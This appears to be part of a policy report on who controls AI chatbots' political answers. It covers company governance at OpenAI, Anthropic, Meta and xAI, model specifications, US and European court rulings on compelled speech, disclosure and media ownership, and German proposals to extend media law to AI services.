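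OpenAI has since given its nonprofit foundation a more specific power. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can stop the release of a model even if it meets the company's safety thresholds. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board, which gives him some distance from the business. But the foundation's and the company's boards still largely overlap, and Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that it is "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." Altman or someone he designates normally decides whether a model is safe to release.

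The committee's power covers safety, which would not obviously include a sentence in ChatGPT's system prompt favouring one political party. California's attorney general can enforce the agreement from outside the company, but he is an elected politician and may have an interest in what ChatGPT tells voters about his record.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses four of the company's seven directors, and the founders normally choose the other three. The founders also helped to select the first trustees. Trustees choose their own successors, as the Scott Trust's members do, but unlike the Scott Trust, Anthropic's trust doesn't fund the company. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement was "a gamble of sorts on the character" of the trustees.

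For one of the trust's four seats, the board's nominating committee can refuse the trust's nominee, or refuse to let the trust remove the occupant without alleging misconduct, and send the decision to a vote of employees, according to a TechCrunch report summarised by Ifeng (2026). That seat can decide who has a majority, because without it the trust and the founders would have three directors each. Daniela Amodei, the company's president and a founder, sits on the nominating committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, which carries a Reuters report. So the founders could ask employees to settle a serious dispute, much as employees settled OpenAI's in 2023.

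Anthropic's trust can stop company decisions only indirectly, if at all, although Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) describes it as having that power. Anthropic's filing denies the trustees any authority over day-to-day management or strategy, as Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) points out. The trustees could replace directors who allowed Claude to be slanted, but they don't approve Claude's instructions. Outsiders also knew little about the terms that bind the trustees. In October 2026, shortly before Anthropic filed to sell shares, loops's *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026) noted that neither the trust agreement nor a related voting agreement was public.

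Meta's Oversight Board, which began work in 2020, hears appeals from users of Meta's social networks. Its rulings on particular posts bind Meta, but its policy advice doesn't. Meta funds the board through an irrevocable trust, so the company can't take back money it has already given, but it decides whether to give more. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg ended Meta's American fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hateful speech. Three months later the board complained that Meta had announced the changes hastily, but it had no power to reverse them. Meta designed the board to judge users' posts, not the answers of Meta's own chatbot.

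xAI has no equivalent body. It began in 2023 as a benefit corporation, a company with a legal duty to consider the public as well as its shareholders, but had given up that status by May 2024. Elon Musk's own votes now protect him from dismissal.

| Company | Who chooses the top decision-makers | Who can dismiss them | Who pays | Who could go to court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Foundation chooses the board, which chooses the chief executive | The same bodies | Investors and customers | State attorneys general, over the foundation's powers |
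| Anthropic | Trust chooses four directors, founders normally three | Board, for the chief executive | Investors and customers | Shareholders with large enough stakes, over the public-benefit duty |
| Meta | Zuckerberg, through his votes | Zuckerberg | Advertisers | Shareholders, under ordinary company law |
| xAI | Musk, through his votes | Musk | SpaceX | Shareholders, under ordinary company law |

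None of these arrangements gives users, or anyone acting for them, a right to challenge an owner's political instructions. Anthropic's public-benefit duty comes closest, but under Delaware law only shareholders above a minimum stake can sue to enforce it. The duty also requires directors to balance several interests, but doesn't require them to keep answers impartial.

### Model specifications as editorial charters

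A model specification resembles a newspaper's editorial charter in that it publicly sets out what the owner says the product will and won't do. OpenAI's is unusually direct about the owner's conduct. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI promises that in products such as ChatGPT it will "never use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity". It also says it intends to optimise answers for the user's benefit and not for revenue. If OpenAI keeps its promise, it can't use hidden instructions to do what xAI did to Grok in 2025.

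The promise about system messages doesn't cover training, where an owner could produce a more lasting slant. The Model Spec also ranks instructions by who gives them. Its fixed rules come first, then instructions that only OpenAI can supply, then those of outside developers and users. This ranking protects ChatGPT's rules from customers but not from OpenAI, which writes the fixed rules.

In *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic wants Claude to consider legal, financial and reputational harm that its behaviour could cause the company. Otherwise, Claude should give Anthropic's interests no special weight when it informs or advises people, and should assess the company as candidly as it would anything else. A journalist who wants help with a critical story about Anthropic should therefore get the same help as one investigating a competitor. The exception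 for reputational harm leaves some room for argument, since an accurate story can also harm a company's reputation.

These documents affect the product more directly than a newspaper's charter does. Anthropic uses the constitution to generate training data and to rank possible answers, so a new sentence can change how later models behave. At OpenAI, any employee can propose a change, and a broad group of staff from different departments approves the final version. Dozens of employees have written parts of the document. This is a sensible way to catch mistakes, but a consensus among employees is a weaker check on a determined owner than an outsider's veto. The first question Mowshowitz's *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* raises about Anthropic's document is how and when it will be amended. Anthropic has published the names of the lead authors, but it can rewrite the document when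 it likes.

Owners can also follow the text and still miss its purpose. OpenAI (2025) acknowledges that its models don't yet fully reflect the Model Spec and that the public version may leave out details, so a slanted answer doesn't prove that OpenAI broke its promise. OpenAI has published tests that compare its models with the Model Spec, which should help outsiders spot a persistent gap.

### Whether a chatbot has an editor to protect

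The arrangements used at newspapers all depend on an identifiable editor. At an AI company, several teams share the decisions an editor would make, and none of them reads the answers before users do. A law protecting "the editor" of ChatGPT would therefore not protect any identifiable person, and the company could move the important decisions to someone the law didn't cover.

Newspapers have had a milder version of this problem. Talking Biz News reported that after Brauchli left, the Dow Jones committee and News Corporation amended their agreement to cover whoever makes the key news and editorial decisions, "whatever their titles". An AI company could similarly define the protected role as the person or group that approves changes to the specification, the consumer system prompt and the guidelines for rating political answers. Somebody already has to approve these changes, so an editor is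 hard to find partly because of how the companies have chosen to organise themselves.

A deeper form of the objection concerns the legitimacy of the employees who shape a chatbot's answers. Readers know a newspaper editor's name and can judge the paper's record, but few users of Claude or ChatGPT could name any of these employees. Protecting them from their chief executive could give a small, unelected group power that nobody can take away, and its members may have a slant of their own. The GPT models' left-leaning answers didn't require an order from an owner. These concerns are a good reason not to give model designers the freedom of a newspaper editor. They are a weaker objection to a rule that protects designers only when they refuse to break a published commitment, because the public can read the commitment and argue about it.

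### Protecting a person, a text or a right to object

A head of model behaviour would at least give the public someone to question. The company would need an outside body's consent to dismiss that person or reduce the job's authority, but it could still eliminate the job through a reorganisation. In September 2025 OpenAI folded its model behaviour team of about 14 people into the larger post-training group, and the team's founding leader moved to a new project. There is no sign of a political motive, but an owner with one could do the same thing. The Brauchli case also suggests that the outside body should have to approve any resignation that comes with a payment, and should choose or at least approve the successor.

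A published specification with a change log doesn't depend on anyone's courage. OpenAI already publishes dated versions of its Model Spec, and argues that written rules restrain a company because it has to change them openly. A useful log would also cover system prompts and political filters, and record who requested and who approved each change. An owner could still alter the training data without changing the text, or give the order orally. But employees who carried out the order would know they were contradicting a public document, and wouldn't have to judge for themselves whether it was biased.

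An outside trustee could refuse a change before it reached users if the company had to give advance notice. Both Murdoch cases show how little a guardian can do after the event. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust already receives advance notice of certain actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model, according to loops. The company could add changes to how Claude discusses elections or Anthropic itself. The trust's main power, choosing directors, is too slow and too drastic for a dispute about one sentence in a prompt. Engineers sometimes have to fix a prompt within hours, as xAI did when Grok praised Hitler, so a trustee could review urgent changes a few days later and order the company to withdraw them. The trustee would also need a budget that the owner can't cut, staff who understand the models, and the right to go to court.

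**Whistleblower rights** would help expose orders that never appear in a log. Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct or danger to the public, and in the United States a private owner who slants a chatbot usually breaks no law. An employee who revealed such an order could therefore lose her job and face a claim for breach of confidence, and her shares may be at risk too. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit documents threatened departing employees with the loss of vested equity if they refused to promise never to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the threat after journalists exposed it. The law could protect any employee who reports that a company has secretly departed from its published specification, so that she would not have to prove political bias.

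Employees won't always side with outside overseers. At OpenAI in 2023, they used their power to bring back the chief executive the board had dismissed, and many owned shares whose value depended on the company's survival. A rule that relies on staff to resist an owner will work best where they can report interference without losing their savings.

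## What courts allow governments to require

A legislature that imposed safeguards like these on a chatbot company would have to defend them in court. American judges treat the First Amendment as a limit on government that restricts laws compelling speech as well as laws suppressing it. European judges also protect owners' freedom of expression, but they have held that a state can violate freedom of expression by letting a few companies keep others out of the media.

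American cases often depend on how strictly judges review a law. Strict scrutiny usually applies when a law targets what someone says. The government then needs a compelling interest and the narrowest possible rule, and it usually loses. Under intermediate scrutiny, the government needs an important interest and a rule that fits its purpose reasonably closely, and it often succeeds if it has evidence.

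### Balance on the air and in print

The Pennsylvania station that refused Fred Cook free time to reply argued that the First Amendment let it choose its own programmes. In *Red Lion Broadcasting v. FCC* (1969), the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. The justices reasoned that because frequencies were scarce, the government could have made applicants take turns on each one, so it could also give a whole frequency to one company and require it to air other people's views. Dobson Santiago's *The Listener’s First Amendment* notes that the Court called the right of viewers and listeners, not that of broadcasters, "paramount".

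Broadcasters warned that stations would avoid controversial topics to escape the duty. The Court thought this speculative but said it could reconsider if experience proved them right. The FCC agreed with the broadcasters in 1985 and then dropped the fairness doctrine. The Court has never overruled *Red Lion*.

*Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974) concerned a similar duty for newspapers. A Florida law of 1913 required a paper that attacked a candidate to print his reply free of charge, as prominently as the attack. Pat Tornillo, a teachers' union leader running for the state legislature, demanded space under it after the *Herald* criticised him in editorials. His side argued that a few owners controlled public debate, because of newspaper chains and towns with only one paper. Chief Justice Warren Burger set out that argument at length, but the Court struck the law down unanimously. It reasoned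 that printing replies would cost money and take up space, and that editors might stop criticising candidates to avoid this. Burger added that the law would fail even if replies cost nothing, because it interfered with editors' choice of what to print.

Burger's opinion didn't mention *Red Lion*, although the two duties were nearly the same and both could lead to self-censorship. The cases differed because the broadcaster had a licence to use a scarce frequency. A chatbot has no such licence, and in 1997 the Court declined to extend the scarcity argument to the internet. Burger's remark about cost matters especially for chatbots, which can add a paragraph of opposing argument for almost nothing. If cost had been the only problem with Florida's law, a balance rule for chatbots might have been upheld.

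### Ownership limits and duties to carry others

The Supreme Court has been more tolerant of rules about who may own or control the media. The Associated Press, a news agency that belonged to its member newspapers, let members make it harder for local competitors to join and barred members from supplying news to outsiders. When the government sued under antitrust law, the agency argued that press freedom protected these rules. The Court rejected that defence in 1945. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the First Amendment assumes the public needs information from "diverse and antagonistic sources", and that it doesn't protect publishers who combine to keep others from publishing. The ruling left the agency free to choose its news. By the same reasoning, competition authorities could stop one chatbot company from buying another, but not from winning users with a better product.

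In 1978 the Court unanimously upheld the FCC's ban on new joint ownership of a daily newspaper and a broadcast station in the same community. The FCC had no firm proof that separate owners would express different views, but the justices accepted its judgment that they probably would. The justices relied partly on the scarcity of frequencies and partly on the fact that the rule applied regardless of what an owner published. Only the second reason would help a government that wanted to limit chatbot ownership.

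Without that first reason, an audience cap on cable television companies failed twice in court. Congress told the FCC in 1992 to limit how many subscribers one cable company could reach, and the agency chose 30% of the national total. In 2001 a federal appeals court applied intermediate scrutiny and rejected the figure, because the FCC had not shown a real danger that companies above that limit would collude to shut out programmers. The FCC adopted 30% again, and in 2009 the same court struck it down for ignoring competition from satellite television. A cap on chatbots would need better evidence than the cable cap had. If the leading chatbot has only about 1.3% of the public's news attention, as estimated earlier, a government would find it hard to show that the danger is real today.

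The government can also relax ownership limits. In *FCC v. Prometheus Radio Project* (2021), the challengers said the FCC had loosened its rules without good data on how the change would affect ownership by women and minorities. The Court sided unanimously with the agency, which had asked for evidence, received little and made a reasonable prediction. Administrative law didn't require it to commission its own studies. Under this decision, a regulator with discretion over chatbot ownership could remove a limit about as easily as it had set one. The decision doesn't settle what the First Amendment allows.

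In its most recent ownership case, in January 2025, the US Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese parent, ByteDance, to sell the app or lose access to the American market. The justices relied on the risk that China could obtain data about 170 million American users, not on the government's other argument, that China could secretly manipulate the feed. The ruling therefore helps governments object to a chatbot's foreign owner on security grounds, but gives them little support for objecting to what an owner might make the chatbot say.

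A different kind of plurality rule makes a company carry other people's speech. Congress required cable companies to carry local broadcast stations, and the companies cited *Tornillo* in their challenge, *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC*. In 1994 the Court said that cable resembled neither broadcasting nor print. Cable had no interference problem, so the *Red Lion* reasoning didn't apply. But unlike a newspaper, which can't stop its readers from buying another paper, a cable company controlled the wire into the home and could silence a station with "a mere flick of the switch". The duty to carry stations also didn't depend on what they said. After further evidence, the Court upheld the duty by five votes to four in 1997, noting that about 94% of cable systems didn't have to drop any programming.

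A government that wanted chatbots to include reporting from local newspapers would probably rely on *Turner*. The comparison with cable is weak because a chatbot doesn't control its user's internet connection, and the user can easily switch to a rival. Cable companies also carried programmes unaltered, while a chatbot would have to work the newspaper's reporting into its own text. A duty to show links beside the answer would be easier to defend.

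### Balance on social networks

Florida and Texas passed laws in 2021 meant to make large social networks treat political opinions more equally. The Texas law barred them from removing or demoting posts based on viewpoint, and the Florida law restricted their power to ban candidates. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, challenged both laws. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent the cases back because the lower courts hadn't examined everything the laws covered, which they must do before striking down a whole law.

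Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion explained why Texas would probably lose over the main feeds of Facebook and YouTube. She wrote that a company creates an expressive product when it selects and arranges other people's posts, and that a state may not change that product to achieve "its own vision of ideological balance". If balance is not a legitimate reason to interfere with private speech, a more carefully written law with the same purpose would also fail.

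The opinion left some questions open. Kagan did not rule on feeds that respond only to how users behave. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined her, questioned in a separate opinion whether a company still makes an expressive choice when it lets an AI model decide which posts are hateful. Three other justices said that much of Kagan's discussion wasn't binding. Lower courts have since reached mixed results. Law360's *Google, Meta, Tiktok Still Subject To Calif. Feed Algorithm Law* reports that a federal judge refused to block a California law restricting personalised feeds, finding that the companies had failed to show that it infringed their rights. Masnick and Gellis report on the technology blog Techdirt that the Florida case is going to trial, after Judge Robert Hinkle refused in June 2026 to rule for either side without one.

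### Owners and their employees

American courts have addressed the separation of owners from editors mainly in employment disputes. In 1937 the Supreme Court upheld an order that the Associated Press (AP) reinstate Morris Watson, an editor it had dismissed for union activity. The Court said publishers have no special immunity from general laws, and that the AP could still dismiss an editor who failed to follow its editorial policy.

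In a later dispute over editorial control, journalists at the *Santa Barbara News-Press* organised a union and demanded that the paper's owner, Wendy McCaw, stop intervening in news coverage. The paper dismissed several of them, and the federal labour board ordered it to take them back. In 2012 an appeals court overturned the order. It held that the First Amendment gives the publisher, not reporters, authority over a newspaper's content, and that the employees had mainly been fighting for that authority.

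A chatbot company could probably make the same argument against a law that barred its owner from giving political instructions, or that gave its model designers an editor's independence. A law protecting whistleblowers in any industry would be much safer from a constitutional challenge. A fraud suit against an owner who promised customers not to use secret political instructions and then used them would also be much safer, since the Constitution doesn't protect deceptive advertising.

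### Facts that companies must disclose

In 1913 the Supreme Court upheld the 1912 newspaper disclosure law because its requirements were conditions for receiving a cheap postal rate that the government didn't have to offer. Chatbot companies receive no such subsidy, so a disclosure law for them would probably have to rely on later rulings about advertising.

The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised to women injured by a contraceptive device. He promised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees but didn't mention that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio discipline him for the omission. Under *Zauderer*, a government can make a business give "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its services if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly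 burdensome. In 2018 the Court refused to apply the test to a California law that made clinics opposed to abortion tell patients about state-funded abortions, because the notices concerned the state's services rather than the clinics' own and the subject was controversial.

Part of California's social media transparency law failed because it required companies to report opinions as well as facts. Large networks had to report twice a year whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation, and what they did about such posts. A district judge applied *Zauderer* and let the law stand. In September 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reversed that decision in *X Corp. v. Bonta*. It held that the reports weren't commercial speech, because they made a company describe its views on contested political subjects, and that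 the requirement probably failed strict scrutiny. California settled in February 2025 and agreed not to enforce the reporting provisions, but the duty to publish terms of service survived.

xAI is now using that precedent against California's training-data law, AB 2013, which has applied since January 2026. Developers have to publish a "high-level summary" of their datasets covering 12 topics, including the sources or owners, the number and types of data points, licensing, personal information, and how and why the company cleaned the data. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, describes the statute as modest on its face. xAI says it compels speech and takes trade secrets without compensation.

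Judge Jesus Bernal refused on 4 March 2026 to suspend the law while the case continues. He considered the summaries commercial speech because they help people decide which model to use or trust, according to extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026). He declined to apply *Zauderer*, noting that the Supreme Court has rarely used it outside cases about misleading advertisements. Instead he applied an intermediate test, which requires a rule to directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary. He found it a "distinct possibility", but not likely, that xAI would win under that test.

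Bernal also found nothing in the law's text to support xAI's complaint that California was trying to influence Grok's opinions. He wrote that some people might use the summaries to avoid models they think are politically biased, but that consumers are entitled to do that. His reasoning would help defend a law that required companies to disclose their owners or search partners. It would help less if legislators said they wanted to correct the chatbots' politics.

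The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that xAI wants the court to apply strict scrutiny and says that even a partial list of sources could help its rivals. California replies that the company hasn't identified any specific secret it would have to reveal. Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where the power to demand information would end. The court had not ruled by 28 November, and the disclosure requirement remains in force.

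The decision in xAI's lawsuit against California could affect much more than training data. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes its brief supporting California, which argues that transparency laws can break developers' control over information about their systems. Legal experts who spoke to Transformer for *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* feared that a broad ruling for xAI could undermine existing and future laws. Lawfare warns that courts are becoming less predictable on compelled disclosure and that how a statute is drafted matters more than many policymakers assume.

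A legislator could reduce the risk by asking for facts that a company already has, such as the names of its controlling shareholders, the dates it changed its system prompt, and the news publishers it pays. Asking the company to define political bias and report how it corrects the problem would invite the objections that succeeded in *X Corp.* Requiring it to publish the prompt's full text carries an intermediate risk, because the text is a fact about the product but may also record editorial choices and trade secrets. Coleman (2026), in slides for Kentucky legislators, observes that courts often strike down demands for subjective, editorial or overly burdensome disclosures.

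Courts also sometimes block requirements to disclose who paid for political content. In 2019 an appeals court stopped Maryland from making newspapers publish details about who bought online political advertisements and keep records for state inspectors. The court held that the state had burdened news publishers to deal with foreign interference that mostly took place on social networks.

Compulsory warnings are also a problem because they can force a company to state an unwelcome opinion about its own product. A government would do this if it required a notice like the one that roughly halved a chatbot's persuasive effect in experiments, which told users that companies can prompt their models to persuade. Foster (2026), in *NetChoice Sues New York*, makes the same complaint about mental health warnings on social media, which the trade group NetChoice challenged on 13 November. A court has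 already blocked a similar Colorado requirement, according to Law360's *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law*.

### Whether a chatbot's answers are speech, and whose

All these precedents assume that someone is speaking. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, the first federal judge to consider whether a chatbot's output is speech, left the question open. Megan Garcia had sued Character Technologies after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, killed himself following months of conversations with one of its companion chatbots. The company argued that its users had a right to receive the chatbot's words. Conway agreed that it could assert its users' rights, but said she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech at that stage.

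In her order, quoted by Courthouse News, Conway said the company had compared its chatbot to protected media without explaining how they were similar. She also drew on Barrett's doubts in *Moody*. She let Garcia's claims proceed to the extent that they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas expressed in it. FIRE, a free-speech group, wanted an immediate appeal and warned in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) that early decisions about new technologies can become "defaults" for decades. The parties settled in January 2026, before any appeals court reviewed the order.

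In the same month, Georgia judge Tracie Cason treated a chatbot's words more like a publisher's. Radio host Mark Walters had sued OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT falsely described him as an embezzler. Cason ruled for OpenAI, partly because Walters had not proved the degree of fault that the First Amendment requires when a public figure sues. Dobson Santiago points out that Cason applied a free-speech rule without deciding whether the chatbot's words were protected speech.

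Later cases haven't settled the matter. In July 2026, Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?* found that courts had given no definitive guidance. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that a widow is contesting OpenAI's free-speech defence in a suit over a shooting at Florida State University. In October, a federal appeals court suspended Minnesota's ban on AI tools that create fake nude images while xAI appeals, in a one-sentence order that gave no reasons (MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit*, 2026). The lower court had refused xAI's request mainly because the company waited until days before the law took effect, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*.

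The case for protecting chatbot output as speech can rest on the rights of companies and users, without claiming that chatbots have rights. In comments on a Federal Trade Commission draft about biased AI, the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) argues that the speech is the company's, because the company selects training material and sets policies for the answers. It compares chatbots to search engines, whose results several federal district courts have protected, including those of a Chinese company accused of leaving out pro-democracy material. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) says that users also make expressive choices when they write prompts. It warns that without protection, the government could ban chatbots that criticise it.

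Others argue from the reader's right to receive information, which TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) considers the strongest argument for protection. Dobson Santiago finds support in a 1965 case in which the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the post office delivered foreign communist propaganda only to Americans who asked for it. The recipients won on their own rights, even though the foreign governments that sent the material might have had none. Eric Goldman, a law professor, is less comfortable with this approach. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on his blog, he argues that it let Character Technologies avoid saying whether it was the publisher, and that the company gave up its best arguments as a result. He also considers it plainly wrong to deny that strings of words are speech.

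On the other side, Columbia Journalism Review cites the argument that a language model assembles probable sequences of words without any intention to communicate. The National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case* reports that Garcia's lawyers made a similar argument, saying that output needs a human's expressive intent behind it to be protected. The company can't easily supply that intent, because nobody there reads an answer before the user does, and the same model will write for or against almost anything. Critics also fear that if every rule about a chatbot's words had to pass a demanding constitutional test, companies could use free speech to escape ordinary consumer law.

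Some supporters of First Amendment protection accept limits that partly address that concern. Lyons (2026) says in *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability* that the law can still punish output that falls outside the First Amendment. Dobson Santiago would protect the ideas a chatbot conveys but let governments regulate how it works, for example by requiring age checks. He admits that this distinction fails when the harmful part of the design is what the chatbot says.

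Under his distinction, political slant is protected. A balance rule regulates an answer because of its ideas, and a user who asks about immigration wants to read those ideas. The argument about missing intent is also weakest when an owner has ordered the slant, because a person has then made the choice Barrett was looking for. The company's claim is weaker when the slant emerges from training without anyone choosing it, but its users could still assert their right to read the answers. Courts are therefore likely to protect most political answers, even if they let parents sue over a companion chatbot's design.

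### Europe's duty to protect pluralism

The European Court of Human Rights applies a treaty that binds Britain and all EU members. Article 10 protects freedom of expression but lets states restrict it by law when necessary in a democratic society. The court also reads the article as requiring states to act.

Centro Europa 7, an Italian company, won a national television licence in 1999 but received no frequencies for almost ten years. Successive laws let existing channels, including one owned by Silvio Berlusconi's Mediaset, keep the frequencies they were using. In 2012 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Italy had violated Article 10 and awarded the company €10 million. It said that, besides not interfering, a state must have laws and administrative arrangements that guarantee effective pluralism, because a powerful economic or political group that dominates broadcasting can put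 pressure on editors.

An American court would look for something the government had done to the company. The Strasbourg court also considered what Italy had failed to do about the company's competitors. But the case concerned frequencies that the state allocated, and the judgment left governments free to choose their methods. So a rival of ChatGPT could hardly use it to demand a cap on OpenAI's audience, though a government that had imposed one could cite it in defence.

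*NIT v. Moldova* (2022) shows that a state may also require balance within a single outlet. NIT was a national television channel that supported the Communist opposition. Moldovan law required balanced news, and the regulator repeatedly found that NIT's bulletins favoured one party and attacked the government. After several lesser penalties, it revoked the channel's licence in 2012. The European Court of Human Rights upheld the revocation by 14 votes to 3.

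NIT argued that viewers could find other opinions on other channels, and a chatbot company would probably make the same argument about its competitors. The judges replied that a state may combine internal and external pluralism. They gave weight to the regulator's safeguards against political interference, the gradual penalties, and NIT's right to apply for a new licence after a year. They considered Moldova's policy rather strict and noted that it dated from a time when the country had few national frequencies.

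The European Court of Human Rights also relied on broadcasting's special influence when it narrowly upheld Britain's ban on political advertising on television and radio in 2013. It found no evidence that the internet had become influential enough to make special rules for broadcasters unnecessary, and it thought online content had less impact because people chose what to see. A government that wanted a balance rule for chatbots would have to show that their influence is more like television's than the internet's. The experiments on open persuasion would support the government's case, while the small effects of covert slant and the low use of chatbots for news would support the company's.

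British courts have allowed the media regulator, Ofcom, to require balance even from a broadcaster that sees itself as correcting an imbalance in other media. RT, the Russian state channel, argued that Ofcom should take into account that opposing views dominated other media. The High Court rejected that argument in 2020 and upheld a £200,000 fine for breaches of due impartiality.

The European Union's Court of Justice, in Luxembourg, tests whether a restriction suits its purpose. Italy had barred any company with over 40% of the electronic communications sector's revenue from earning more than 10% of the revenue in a broadly defined media sector, and its regulator used the rule against the French group Vivendi's stake in Mediaset. In 2020 the court accepted that pluralism could justify ownership limits but rejected these thresholds, because revenue from telephone and internet services was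 not clearly connected to influence over the media. A limit based on a chatbot company's total revenue would have the same defect.

The Luxembourg court has also limited disclosure, in this case to protect privacy. In 2022 it struck down an EU rule that gave anyone access to registers of companies' real owners, though it accepted that journalists could have a legitimate interest in the information. A law would be easier to justify if it required disclosure only of people with influence over a chatbot's answers, and explained why users needed to know. Employees who expose an owner's secret instructions also have some protection. In 2023 the Strasbourg court ruled for Raphaël Halet, who had leaked clients' tax documents from the accounting firm where he worked, because the public interest outweighed the harm to his employer.

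### Which obligations would probably survive

The table predicts how likely each obligation is to survive a court challenge, ranking them from 1 (most likely) to 8 (least likely). In the cases described here, courts have tested only one of these obligations, California's training-data law, on a chatbot company, and that case is unfinished.

| Obligation for chatbot companies | United States | Europe |
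|---|---|---|
| Merger review under competition law | 1: general law, indifferent to content | 1: an established power that also serves pluralism |
| Protection for employees who report secret interference | 2: safe if it doesn't give staff control of content | 3: the public interest can outweigh confidentiality |
| Facts about owners, payments and training data | 3: likely, but the Ninth Circuit may demand more justification | 2: likely, within privacy limits |
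| Cap on one owner's share of the audience | 4: possible with strong evidence of harm | 4: likely if the cap measures influence on opinion |
| Warnings written by the government | 5: doubtful unless plainly factual | 5: likely if accurate and proportionate |
| Reports on how a company defines and corrects bias | 6: unlikely after *X Corp.* | 6: possible if the state doesn't prescribe the answers |
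| Ban on political instructions from the owner | 7: unlikely, because the publisher controls content | 7: uncertain, because the owner also has freedom of expression |
| Balance in political answers | 8: very unlikely after *Tornillo* and *Moody* | 8: possible for a dominant chatbot, with an independent regulator |

The order of the obligations is similar in the United States and Europe, but their chances of surviving a court challenge differ. In the United States, the last three would probably fail however carefully Congress drafted them, because each interferes with a company's control over its own speech. A European court would ask whether the restriction was proportionate, so the design of the rule could decide the case. A duty to mention the main opposing view when someone asks about an election would have a better chance than a duty to balance every political answer, and a fine would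 be easier to defend than a ban on the chatbot.

American courts have traditionally upheld limits on media ownership, but a cap on chatbot ownership is harder to defend in court than a disclosure rule. Most of the limits that survived depended on broadcast licences, and courts twice rejected the ownership cap for cable companies, which don't need those licences. However, if the Ninth Circuit accepts xAI's argument for strict scrutiny, even a requirement to list datasets could become harder to defend than a cap.

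## European and British efforts to bring chatbots under media law

European courts give governments more freedom than American courts do to protect media plurality. Germany's states have drafted rules that would extend their test for excessive power over public opinion to AI companies. The EU has no media law written for chatbots and relies on three broader laws, which cover news outlets, large online services and AI products. Britain relies mainly on a merger test that applies when somebody buys a news business.

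### German law as it stands

Germany's 16 states are responsible for media law. They share the Interstate Media Treaty (*Medienstaatsvertrag*) of 2020, which 14 regional media authorities enforce. All 16 state parliaments must approve any change to it.

The treaty's concentration test applies to television. A company may run as many national channels as it likes unless they give it dominant opinion power. The law presumes dominance when the company's channels together attract 30% of viewing over a year. The threshold falls to 25% if the company also dominates a related media market, or if its television and other media interests together give it as much influence as a 30% share of viewing would. When the lower threshold applies, a company can subtract up to five percentage points from its share by giving airtime to regional programmes and independent producers. A company with dominant opinion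 power can't add channels, and it must sell holdings or accept measures such as giving airtime to outsiders.

A commission known as the KEK applies the test, and its best-known case shows how hard it is to weigh other media against television. In 2006 it stopped Axel Springer, which publishes the tabloid *Bild*, from buying the broadcaster ProSiebenSat.1. The broadcaster had about 22% of viewing. The KEK treated *Bild*'s readership as equivalent to another 17 percentage points and, with Springer's other publications, put the combined influence above 40%. In 2014 the Federal Administrative Court ruled the decision unlawful.

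A chatbot company without television channels has 0% of viewing, so the test can't apply to it, however many Germans ask its chatbot about politics. If the company bought a large broadcaster, the KEK could try to count the chatbot as a related interest, but it would have to justify how it converted conversations into viewing, as it did with *Bild*.

A second set of rules covers media intermediaries, services such as search engines and social networks that select and present other people's journalism. Those with at least a million monthly users in Germany must explain, in understandable language, their main criteria for selecting and ranking content and the weight of each. The largest must not discriminate against journalistic outlets, either by systematically departing from the published criteria without good reason or by using criteria that unfairly hinder an outlet. Usually only the affected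 outlet can complain, not its readers.

These duties only partly fit chatbots. The treaty defines an intermediary as a service that presents others' journalism without combining it into a product of its own, but a chatbot that writes one answer from five articles does combine them. Enforcement is also uncertain. Several large AI companies run their European business from Ireland, and as of October 2025 the EU's Court of Justice had yet to decide whether Germany may enforce the transparency duty against intermediaries based elsewhere.

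### The states' October 2025 paper

That month the states' joint Broadcasting Commission (Rundfunkkommission) discussed its *Vorschläge und Optionen für ein Maßnahmenpaket zur Sicherung der kommunikativen Grundlagen* (2025), a list of reforms drawn up by the states' media officials. The officials named ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews as services that media law should cover. They suggested treating AI services partly as intermediaries and creating a new legal category for those that in effect publish their own content.

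They listed five possible duties for AI services:

- name and link to the sources of an answer
- check whether answers are plausible against reliable sources
- take responsibility for what the AI writes
- respect the constitutional order, as the treaty already requires of media platforms
- give media companies a contact person if the service uses their content.

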